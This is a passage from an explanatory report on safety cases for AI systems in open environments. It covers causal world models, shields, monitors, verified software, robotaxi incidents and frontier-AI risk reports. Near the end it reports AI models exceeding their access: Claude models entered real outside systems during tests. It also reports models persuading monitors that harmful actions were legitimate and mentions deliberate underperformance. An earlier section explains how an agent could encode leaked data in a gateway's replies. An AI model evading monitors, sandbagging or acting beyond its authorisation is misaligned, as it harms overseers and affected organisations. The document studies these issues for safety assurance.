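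They also suggest using the theorem to extract a causal model of a complicated system from an AI that controls it well, when people can't build one themselves. This would help anyone who needs a world model for a safety proof. But the theorem's proof assumes an observer who already knows which variables matter and how the agent's reward depends on them. The invoice agent's makers didn't have a complete list of variables, since their model had none for shared folders.

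### New goals in the same environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop the condition that decisions leave the environment unaffected. They consider agents that can pursue many different goals in one environment, such as reaching a series of states in a given order. Suppose an agent can handle goals of up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that an observer can then work out, from its choices alone, the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

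√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The observer does this by repeatedly asking the agent to pursue either of two incompatible goals and noting which one it chooses. Each choice shows which goal is more achievable, and the observer can estimate the probability from many choices.

The paper presents this as good news for proposals like guaranteed safe AI, because people can extract a better model from a more capable agent. But the formula gives a weaker guarantee for rare events. If an agent handles goals of 50 steps with δ = 4% and an outcome has a 50% chance, the observer can find that chance to within about 10 percentage points. If the outcome has a chance of one in a thousand, the error can be up to 0.65 percentage points, more than six times the chance itself. The agent would have to handle goals of more than 200,000 steps to guarantee an error of at most a tenth of that chance. Accidents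 are usually improbable transitions, and Richens and colleagues note that an agent needn't have learned about those at all.

The theorem also assumes that the probabilities never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other, so nothing irreversible can happen. It doesn't apply to agents that aim only at the immediate result of their next action, and Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities. The original proof assumes the agent sees the whole state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it.

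In an experiment with a randomly generated environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the method worked better than the theorem guarantees. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the accuracy of the extracted model. Yet the model's average error was low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The possible states of a street would be much harder to list than the 20 in this experiment.

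Richens and colleagues compare this theorem with the earlier one and conclude that an agent needs more causal knowledge to cope with new environments than with new goals. An agent may know exactly how air temperature and ice on the road change together from hour to hour, and plan well for any destination, without knowing which causes which. But if somebody salts the road, the agent needs to know that removing the ice won't warm the air. Testing an agent on thousands of tasks in one environment therefore doesn't test the knowledge it will need when the environment changes.

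They also say that openness limits how well anyone can learn a model of the real world, and by their theorem this limits agents too. Where nobody can feasibly learn how things work, an agent can't be guaranteed to succeed at long tasks and will have to learn as it goes.

### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

A developer who can't model the whole environment might still hope to predict what the agent will do in it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer can do this after watching the agent in one environment. They assume that the agent always picks the best action according to its own world model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the training environment.

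In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. Hospitals then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that improves their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues write down two causal models that agree on everything anyone observed in training but differ on what happens with the drug:

| | Treatment A works for | Treatment B works for |
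|---|---|---|
| In training, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the drug, under one model | 20% | 80% |
| With the drug, under the other model | 80% | 40% |

The models make different predictions about how patients with poor blood pressure would respond if it improved, which nobody has observed. Two AIs, each with a different one of these models, would behave identically in training, but for patients on the drug one would choose B and the other would choose A.

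Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. In the simplest case, where a treatment either works or doesn't, the condition comes down to

s × (1 + a) > 1

Here s is the share of training cases that already had the value somebody now imposes, and a is how much better the alternative did in those cases. In the example, 40% of patients already had good blood pressure, and among them B worked for everyone and A worked for half. The left side is therefore 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, and the observer can't rule out A.

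Since a can't be more than 1, s has to be more than one half. If 1% of a car's training trips were on icy roads, an observer can't rule out any decision on a road that somebody has made icy, however well the car did in training. The result is this strict because the observer assumes nothing about the causal structure. An observer who assumed that ice is equally slippery wherever it comes from could rule out many decisions, but that assumption is about the world, and the observer can't get it from the agent's behaviour.

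Bellot and colleagues' result is consistent with the theorem about adaptable agents, which assumes that the observer sees the agent's choices under every intervention. Together, the results suggest that developers should test agents under many deliberate changes to their environment instead of collecting more of the same data. However, developers can only test changes they have thought of.

### Predicting from causes or from everything

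If causal relations are more stable than others, a predictor that uses only causes should lose less accuracy in a new setting. Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained predictors on some domains of each dataset, such as certain groups of people, and tested them on others.

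For each task, they used published research to sort the features. In the diabetes task, they counted education, former smoking, sex and marital status as causal. They counted obesity and diet as only arguably causal, because a diagnosis also changes how people eat. They counted high blood pressure as anti-causal, meaning that diabetes causes it. They then trained about 42,000 models on different sets of features.

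In all 16 tasks, predictors that used every feature had the best accuracy in both old and new domains, within the margin of error. Causal predictors may have been less accurate because they had less information. To predict deaths in hospital, for instance, they had 5 features out of 7,491, and in 7 of the 16 tasks they did little more than predict the most common answer. But they weren't more stable either. In 7 tasks their accuracy fell significantly more between domains than that of predictors with all the features, and it fell less in only one, where they always gave the same answer. Adding anti-causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had any.

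Nastl and Hardt checked whether mistakes in how they sorted the features could explain the result. They removed or added features one at a time, and tried 500 random sets of features for each task. The only exception they found was in predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly. Predictors did better in the new domain without the feature that records which skill the question tests, although the skill surely affects the answer. Algorithms that search for causes in data didn't help. One listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly an effect.

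Nastl and Hardt say their results won't surprise social scientists. Citing Cartwright, they note that smaller classes helped pupils in Tennessee but much less in California. They stress that their results don't contradict causal theory, since these datasets probably don't meet its assumptions.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examined which assumption fails in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They found that many of the features marked as causal were the ones whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains. In the income task, these included place of birth and race. They conclude that either the labels are wrong or unobserved causes interfere, since a complete causal mechanism should stay the same across domains. Many non-causal features kept a stable relation to the outcome, so leaving them out discarded useful information.

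Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, blame hidden causes whose distribution differs between domains. Suppose a predictor of skidding knows whether it is raining but not how cold the road is. Frost on parked cars doesn't make anyone skid, but it is a sign of cold roads. A predictor that uses it will do better, especially in a colder city. Using Nastl and Hardt's sets of features, Reddy and colleagues report these accuracies for a standard method based on decision trees:

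| Features used | Familiar domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% |

A well-known method that looks for relations that are invariant across domains reached only 64.9% in new domains, even with all the features.

Causal predictors do win when the other relations change enough. Machlanski and colleagues show this with invented data, in which the outcome depends on a cause x and is also linked to a non-causal feature r with strength s. Training takes place at s = 1. If r and the random noise both have variance 1, and r is unrelated to x, the average squared errors are

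- with the cause alone: 1 + s²
- with all features: 1 + (1 − s)²

At s = 1, the predictor that uses everything has an error of 1, and the other has an error of 2. If the link reverses, to s = −1, the errors are 5 and 2. They are equal at s = ½, so r is worth using until its link with the outcome has lost half its strength. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which colour agrees with the right answer 98% of the time in training and disagrees 98% of the time in the test. An ordinary predictor's accuracy fell to 14%, while the accuracy of one that used only shape, the real cause, stayed near 85%.

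The reversed link matters more for a safety case, because attackers look for relations they can reverse. If the invoice agent trusts emails with a supplier's logo, the logo is a good sign until a fraudster copies it. Ordinary datasets contain few such changes, so Nastl and Hardt's results don't show which predictor is safer when somebody is trying to fool it.

The results support a modest version of the shielding thesis. Researchers with expert advice and published studies couldn't identify the relations that would hold in the next domain. The tests don't show that a correct and complete causal model would have failed, because nobody had one. They also measured prediction, whereas a safety case usually requires knowing the effects of an intervention.

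Recent work has been more favourable to causal methods. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) tests a method that adapts its assumptions about causal structure to the data, using the task of recognising objects in a style or setting missing from training. On three sets of images, its average gain over standard training ranged from 2.1 to 4.2 percentage points, while methods that assume one fixed kind of invariance brought no consistent gain. But most of the difficulty remains. On one of the three sets, models trained the standard way on the other styles recognise objects in 93% of photographs but only 38% of sketches, and the new method's average gain was smallest on that set, at 2.1 points.

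Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, ask what a small amount of data from the new setting can add. Their example is predicting skin cancer in a new group of patients. One symptom looks different on these patients' skin, and another may or may not. One predictor uses only causes, and the other also uses the doubtful symptom. Finding out which is better requires labelled cases from the new group, however much data there is from the original patients. The number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the difference between the two predictors' errors, and with fewer cases no algorithm can reliably pick the better one. Causal knowledge therefore helps most when the change is large, because a large change makes a bad predictor easy to spot.

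Collecting a few hundred labelled cases is reasonable when it improves diagnosis, but it is harder to justify for a car on ice, where each labelled case is an emergency stop and some end in collisions.

### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

Modern AI systems mostly learn their world models from data, without anyone choosing variables or specifying causal links. Some evidence suggests that they pick up real structure. Richens and Everitt describe a language model that other researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, its predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training.

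In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested this on planets, where the right answer is known. They trained a model to predict orbits, then gave it a small amount of data on a new task, such as predicting the forces on the planets. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should need only a little data to get the forces right. The model predicted orbits very accurately, but the forces it predicted followed a formula that makes no physical sense. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates the cause, this happened even when the model was the size of GPT-2, an early language model, and was trained on 20 billion tokens (small pieces of data).

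The difference matters when the system changes. Newton's law predicts that if the sun's mass doubled, a planet on the earth's circular path would have to go round in 258 days instead of 365, because the period is proportional to 1/√M. A model that has only learned which distances go with which periods around our sun would still predict 365 days. Testing it on more planets around the same sun wouldn't reveal the problem.

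This failure is evidence against the learned model but not against causal models in general, because Newton's law was available and would have given the right answer. The failure also shows that an assessor can't infer, even from very accurate predictions, that a system has learned a relation that will still hold after an intervention. The orbit test was possible because physicists know the true law. An assessor can't run the same test on a model of pedestrians or suppliers' websites, because no such law is known for them.

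### When a planner acts on the predictions

A world model in a safety case also has to guide decisions, and a planner can turn rare errors into frequent ones. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, explains that a planner tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a car compares 1,000 possible plans, and the ten fastest go through a gap that is too narrow for it. If the model wrongly predicts that one of those ten is safe and is right about every other plan, it is 99.9% accurate. But a planner that takes the fastest plan predicted to be safe will choose the one the model got wrong.

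Errors can also pass from one part of a system to the next. In the survey's example, a robot loses track of a hidden obstacle, its model predicts a clear path, its planner chooses that path, and a small delay leaves too little time to stop. Each error might be harmless alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive accuracy isn't enough to establish safety and that researchers still need measurements linking a model's errors to what happens when a complete system acts on them.

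Recorded data are a poor source for those measurements. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* uses the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic. The car can wait, creep forward or accelerate, and other drivers will respond differently to each, but recordings show only the responses to what drivers actually did. A model can take the car's action as an input and still be wrong about actions that drivers rarely tried. If the recordings come from careful drivers, very few will show someone accelerating into a small gap, and those who did probably had good reason to expect the other driver to let them in.

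Engineers can fill some of these gaps by trying the missing manoeuvres on a test track or in a simulator. But the other drivers on a track know they are in a test, and their responses in a simulator come from another model, which engineers have to check against real traffic.

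## Can the environment be made to fit the model?

Engineers who find that a model doesn't fit its environment can change the environment instead of the model. Many driverless metro lines have glass screens along the platform edge, with doors that open only when a train is standing behind them. The designers of the train's control system don't have to predict how people behave near the edge, because people can't get onto the track. In Cartwright's terms, the screens are shielding that engineers have added as part of a nomological machine.

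### Choosing where the system works

An operational design domain protects a system only if something keeps the system inside it. Sometimes the operator can choose a site that is already closed off, such as a mine or a fenced warehouse, or can salt the roads before a frost. Otherwise, the vehicle must not make trips outside the domain.

The car's safety case excluded air temperatures below freezing, but a road can freeze while the air above it is a degree or two above freezing. The operator could raise the limit to 4 °C. If the air falls below 0 °C on 40 nights a year and below 4 °C on 90, the new limit would keep the car out of service on 50 more nights, and on most of those the roads would have been free of ice.

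The weather can also change during a trip, so the cars have to turn back before the temperature reaches the limit. If the temperature never falls by more than 2 °C an hour and no car is more than half an hour from its depot, cars that turn back at 5 °C will be indoors by the time it reaches 4 °C. This rule relies on a small model of the weather, which could be wrong too, but meteorologists have checked weather models for far longer than anyone has checked models of how pedestrians respond to automated cars.

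### Narrow permissions

The invoice agent's makers assumed that data could leave only by email, but the agent also had a browser, a command line and shared folders. They could try to find and block every such route, or they could remove them all and restore only what the job requires.

Suppose the agent runs on a computer whose only connection is to a small gateway program. The gateway lets the agent read both firms' records of the disputed invoice and look up the customer the invoice concerns. The agent can reply to the supplier only by choosing one of four standard sentences and filling in an amount of up to seven digits. The statement "data can leave only through the gateway" is then true because of how the system was built. An assessor can check it by inspecting the connections, and it stays true if the developer replaces the language model.

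The agent can still leak a little information through the gateway. Four sentences and ten million amounts make 40 million possible replies, so each reply can carry about 25 bits. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so a dishonest supplier could hide an instruction in an invoice and receive a customer's phone number encoded as the amounts in two replies. If the gateway accepts only the two amounts in the firms' records, there are eight possible replies, which carry 3 bits each, and sending the phone number takes twelve replies. The agent could also encode data in the timing of its replies, unless the gateway holds all replies until a fixed hour.

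Somebody still has to think of each of these channels, as with shared folders, but they only have to search what one small program lets through, instead of everything an agent can do on the internet.

### Monitors see only what they measure

A runtime monitor that checks every outgoing email will not detect data leaving through a shared folder, and its log will look the same as if nothing had leaked.

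It therefore helps to measure something close to the harm, as a friction monitor does when it detects spilled diesel that nobody had listed. For the agent, this could be the total amount of data leaving the company by any route. Such a monitor would detect the copying of a two-gigabyte customer database, but not the leak of one phone number, which is only a few bytes in a day's ordinary traffic.

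A monitor can also measure the right thing too late for the system to respond safely. Suppose a sensor recognises ice 25 m ahead of a car doing 15 m/s on wet asphalt. The car travels 7.5 m before the brakes take effect, then slows to 9.4 m/s over the remaining 17.5 m of asphalt. It needs another 45 m to stop on the ice. To stop before the ice, the car must be travelling at 12.2 m/s or less when the sensor recognises it.

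False alarms are another problem. If one trip in a thousand encounters ice, and the monitor catches 99% of those but raises an alarm on 1% of the others, then 100,000 trips produce 99 real alarms and 999 false ones. An operator who loses about ten trips to false alarms for every real alarm will want to make the monitor less sensitive.

*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* proposes keeping the world model separate from the component that enforces safety. The world model passes its predictions and any unresolved uncertainty to a safety filter, which accepts, changes or rejects the action. The checks include whether the observations are recent, whether the model applies to the situation, and whether a backup is still feasible.

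### A simpler controller that takes over

A backup controller only has to bring the system to a safe state, so the car's backup could be designed only to brake as hard as possible, even if the main controller is a neural network that nobody can analyse.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Suppose a small program checks ten times a second whether the backup could still stop the car if it took over at the next check. At 15 m/s on wet asphalt, the backup needs 36.2 m to stop, and the car covers 1.5 m between checks. The program must therefore switch while a stationary obstacle is still at least 37.7 m away. The sensors see 40 m, which leaves a margin of 2.3 m. If the network can't push the car above 15 m/s, the proof has to cover only the switch and the brakes, and it holds whatever else the network does.

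Ammann's 2026 thesis for the British programme describes the same setup, with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup whose combined behaviour has a certificate. This arrangement lets people use a powerful controller without trusting it. But the guarantee still depends on friction being at least 0.4 and the obstacle staying where it is. If the switch uses the same camera as the network, fog will leave both without usable images.

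A safe state also has to exist. A car can usually stop, but *Rethinking World Models* points out that a humanoid robot carrying a load on slippery ground may have to shift its footing before it can safely wait. Even for a car, waiting repeatedly can block a junction or make other drivers behave less predictably. The invoice agent can stop and hand the case to a person, which is safe unless it has cancelled one payment and not yet made the replacement.

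### Approval for a limited time

An approval that expires limits how long a system can run on a model that has gone out of date. Suppose that changes which make the model wrong occur at random, r times a year on average, and that each renewal finds and corrects them. If approvals last T years, the share of time the system spends running on a wrong model is

1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

With one such change a year, this is 37% for yearly approvals and 4% for monthly ones. Monthly approvals take more work, since somebody has to do twelve reviews a year instead of one.

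The formula assumes that the review detects what has changed. If the invoice agent's tests don't cover shared folders, the agent can pass them every month while leaking data all year. An attacker who learns of a weakness may also exploit it within an afternoon, before the next review. Time limits are therefore better suited to gradual changes, such as drivers getting used to automated cars. For sudden changes that the company can detect, such as a new version of the language model, the company would do better to let the approval lapse as soon as the change happens.

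### Proved software

A gateway or a switch protects nothing if an attacker can take it over through a bug in its code. For a small program, people can rule this out by proof. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the core of an operating system) that decides which programs may use which memory and devices. Its developers proved that the code meets its specification. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

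The American defence research agency DARPA used seL4 in HACMS, a programme to build vehicles that hackers can't take over. If an attacker took control of one onboard program, such as the one running a camera, the kernel was supposed to keep the attacker from reaching the others. Ammann reports that the verified components withstood sustained attacks by hired hackers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

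This is good evidence that a proved shield can work outside the laboratory, even against people trying to break it. But the kernel's environment is unusually easy to model, because programs can affect the kernel only through a fixed list of requests, and the people who wrote the model also wrote that list.

For years the proofs took so much work that this approach was limited to small programs. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic restated what each test checks as a theorem about all inputs. Claude then wrote a proof, and Rocq's kernel, a small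 program that checks proofs, verified it.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. Testing could not have covered all such inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits. The work took a few weeks.

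A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), says the proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. According to the report, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow (writing past the end of allotted memory) in a library for reading XML files.

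The 180 million lines are 900 times as many as for seL4, but they prove something weaker. The seL4 proof covers everything the kernel is specified to do. A library that never crashes can still return the wrong answer, and EconoTimes notes that the guarantee doesn't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

The proofs are also about a modelled computer, which runs one thread at a time, has a fixed amount of memory, uses a RISC-V processor and matches the project's description of Linux. A company can meet several of these conditions by refusing larger files, running the library in a single thread and reserving enough memory. The processor condition is harder to meet because most servers and phones use other types. A compiler turns the same source code into different instructions for each type, and the proof covers only the RISC-V instructions.

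### Where proved systems failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined what happens at the edge of a proof. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several computers keep copies of the same data. Each system came with a machine-checked proof. They found 16 bugs:

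| Where the bug lay | Number |
|---|---|
| The layer connecting the proved code to the network, the disk and the operating system | 11 |
| The verification tools | 3 |
| The specifications | 2 |
| The proved protocols that keep the copies consistent | 0 |

The connecting layer failed because the network and the disk didn't behave as the proofs assumed. Verdi's server could handle a request only if it arrived in one piece, so it crashed when the network delivered one in parts, as networks often do. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged messages by a method that can lose or repeat them. Verdi also deleted its old backup file before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

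Some of the failures resemble those of the car and the invoice agent. A client of Verdi could put a line break inside a request, and the server would treat the text after it as a second command, much as an invoice agent might obey a sentence hidden in an invoice. Another failure was a crash in code that Verdi's developers had generated from proved code. That code ran out of a kind of memory that the proof had no variable for when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

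The errors in the specifications did no immediate damage, but they made the proofs weaker than users might have thought. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to switch off the code that discards repeated requests, and the verifier still accepted the program. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and interpreted the property in question differently. Two of the bugs in the verification tools could make a verifier accept an incorrect program.

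The proofs still have value. Protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and well-established systems without proofs have many errors in theirs, but the researchers found none in the protocols of the proved systems. IronFleet, which had the least unproved code, had no bugs in its connecting layer. The layers that contained the bugs were usually only a few hundred lines long, so the researchers knew where to test, and their tools can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The researchers caution that three research prototypes are a small sample.

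More recent projects have had the same problem. A post on the blog kirancodes.me describes a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in the language Lean. Tests later revealed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which all Lean programs depend on. Category Labs, which is verifying parts of the Monad blockchain, reports that a proof can miss errors when the running program differs from the model used in the proof.

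This boundary matters more when proofs are easy to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked a model to formalise some of the company's software and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't show whether the code is correct, because the hard part is now choosing the specification and the assumptions. Ammann also expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people audit them.

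### Robotaxis at the edge of their domain

Robotaxis have an operating domain, monitors and a backup, and they show how these measures work in a real city. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went out. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from staff that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that staff fell behind, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

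Asking a person for help is a sensible backup if cars run into trouble independently, but a power cut affects them all together, as the tsunami at Fukushima affected the diesel generators. Suppose five requests normally arrive each minute and ten people can each answer two a minute, which gives the staff four times the capacity they need. If a power cut raises the rate to 60 requests a minute, 400 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the last of them will wait another 20 minutes.

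A different kind of failure involved school buses, which American drivers must not pass while children are getting on or off. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars that school year, at least five of them after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them. In December, Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA in the form of a software update.

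A stopped school bus is foreseeable, and the rule about it is in every driver's handbook. Waymo's cars broke that rule while inside their domain. A narrower domain would have prevented this, and the school district asked for one that kept the cars off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off pupils, until the problem was fixed. Waymo declined to stop service during those hours, when many people also want a taxi.

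General-purpose agents have weaker shields than robotaxis. In 2026, AI developers disclosed cases in which agents acted outside the tasks people had authorised.

### A programme that turned to cybersecurity

The programme that Dalrymple started at ARIA has moved towards software, where shields are easiest to build, but not for that reason. It had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop AI that could work with the programme's tools. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled this because he thought many of the abilities he wanted to pay for would soon arrive anyway. Every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. The money went into the mathematical tools instead.

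Ammann repeats this reason in a thesis of May 2026 and adds a political one. The programme had hoped to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through a gatekeeper that checks its actions against a world model. Timely international agreement on this has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The programme also says that events have refuted its earlier hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

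ARIA says its conviction in the original vision is unchanged, and the thesis still lists energy grids, transport and medical devices as later applications.

The new work is also a fair test of engineered shields. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple suggests a formally verified firewall as a demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent their signals over dedicated wires that few outsiders could reach, but many now send them over the internet. A verified firewall would use software to restore part of the protection that operators gave up.

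Ammann's programme has since put £22 million into eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under its current call for proposals, it asks each team to state its threat model and assumptions and to prove its security properties under them. A separate team then attacks the result. If the attackers get in despite a correct proof, they have found a false assumption.

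### The price of a shield

Sifakis (2026) writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that traditional engineering gets its reliability from formal verification, testing, fault tolerance and known operating limits. Safety-critical systems may have to fail no more than about once in 10⁸ hours, which he says AI components alone can't currently guarantee. He also notes that the range of goals an agent can pursue indicates how autonomous it can be. For example, a car that can handle overtaking and junctions has much more autonomy than one that only keeps to its lane. Operating limits make a system easier to assure by removing some of those goals, which also reduces its autonomy.

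For the invoice agent, the exchange looks like this:

| What the agent may do | How data could leave | Disputes it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of four sentences and one of two recorded amounts | At most 3 bits per reply, if replies go out at a fixed hour | Those where one firm's record is right |
| Write emails to approved suppliers | In anything it writes to them | Also those that need an explanation |
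| Browse the web, run programs and use shared folders | By routes nobody can list | Nearly all |

An ordinary program could probably have handled most of the first row. The company bought a general-purpose agent for the disputes in the last row, where the answer might be in an old email or on a delivery firm's website. A shield that makes the safety case easy removes much of the reason for using the agent, and staff who keep having to finish its work will ask for exceptions. Each exception may be reasonable, but after twenty of them the gateway may no longer block much.

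Making the environment fit the model doesn't always mean giving up so much. In the library project, Claude could look for proofs in any way it liked, because Rocq's kernel would reject a wrong one. The shield limited what people accepted from the AI without limiting how it worked, so they lost little of its generality. The DNA gatekeeper works similarly, since the machine makes only the sequences on the list, however somebody came up with them.

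This requires a check that is easy to run, reliable and close to what people care about. Such checks exist for mathematics, much of software, and a car braking for stationary obstacles, but nobody has one for whether an email to a supplier is fair, truthful and discreet. The company can have a person read each email before it is sent, but the agent then saves less work, and a person who approves two hundred emails a day will also miss problems.

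## Which safety claims about AI in open environments can still be defended?

Nobody has a reliable automatic check for most of what a general-purpose AI agent does, so developers have to argue for its safety in other ways. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have mostly argued that their systems can't do serious harm. This argument still needs a model of the environment, because how much harm a system can do depends on who uses it, with what tools and against what defences. It would avoid that need only if the system couldn't do serious harm in any environment.

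### Arguments from inability

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives an early and detailed argument of this kind about cyberattacks. It breaks the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into smaller claims. One is that the model can't make a non-expert as good as a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Developers can't test that on a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks in which the solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. If the model scores below a threshold for apprentice-level skill, based on expert judgment or experiments, the developer concludes that it doesn't turn non-experts into apprentices.

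Using exercise scores to judge whether a model could help someone attack a power grid requires several causal assumptions. The scores must depend on the same skills as real attacks, and must keep doing so after developers start training models on similar exercises. The testers must also have found everything the model can do, but they may miss capabilities that an attacker could bring out with better tools or undisclosed software flaws.

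A further assumption is that releasing the model won't change how many attacks people attempt. Suppose non-experts make 1,000 attempts a year to break into such systems, and one in a thousand succeeds. If a model leaves their skill unchanged but saves them so much work that they make 20,000 attempts, there will be 20 successful attacks instead of one. Cartwright's point about smaller classes applies here too, because introducing a cause also changes other things that matter. Goemans and colleagues recognise the gap and call for research on how AI might make attacks larger or more frequent.

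Their template also assumes that some lists of possibilities are complete. For example, it assumes that a test can understate a model's ability only if the testers don't try hard enough or the model deliberately underperforms. For new types of attack, which nobody can list, they rely on monitoring after release, but they warn that harm could come faster than anyone can respond. They also treat every claim as either true or false, and suggest that later work attach probabilities. This could matter a lot, because if an argument needs twelve independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 54%.

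By 2026, developers could no longer make this argument for some leading models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

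The assumption that failed here was about an artificial environment that people had built to be closed, so it should have been among the easiest in AI safety to check.

When developers can no longer argue that a model is unable to do harm, Goemans and colleagues see two main alternatives. Developers can argue for control, meaning that safeguards would stop the model from doing harm, or for trustworthiness, meaning that it would behave well even if it could do harm. Later templates allow a wider range of arguments. Lee and colleagues offer patterns for models that keep changing, and for models that can't be tested against a correct answer because none exists, which developers instead compare with the process being replaced. Their example is a government system for evaluating tenders. They stress that developers discover what a model can do only after training it, so each discovery can change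 what the safety case has to cover.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's risk reports come close to full safety cases for frontier models. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), rated the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

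Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating with eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others are that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several kinds of misalignment. Claim 7, that "threat modeling is sufficient", is the premise that the threat model is adequate to the environment, and the other claims are of little use without it. About two of the report's 186 pages cover this claim, compared with about nine on covert capabilities.

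METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this argument on 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. According to a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), METR agreed that the risk was low as of 15 July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

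METR's more specific criticisms concern how tests relate to the real setting. Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert capabilities to judge whether a model could evade the company's monitoring. METR considered this a poor proxy, partly because it left out ways of persuading a monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, which models later did in real incidents. Some incidents also involved a kind of misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely, which cast doubt on its argument. After seeing unpublished examples, METR judged the monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested. It recommended testing the whole monitoring system by having people attack it, and adding to the list of threats the possibility that AI might corrupt the company's own decisions about safety.

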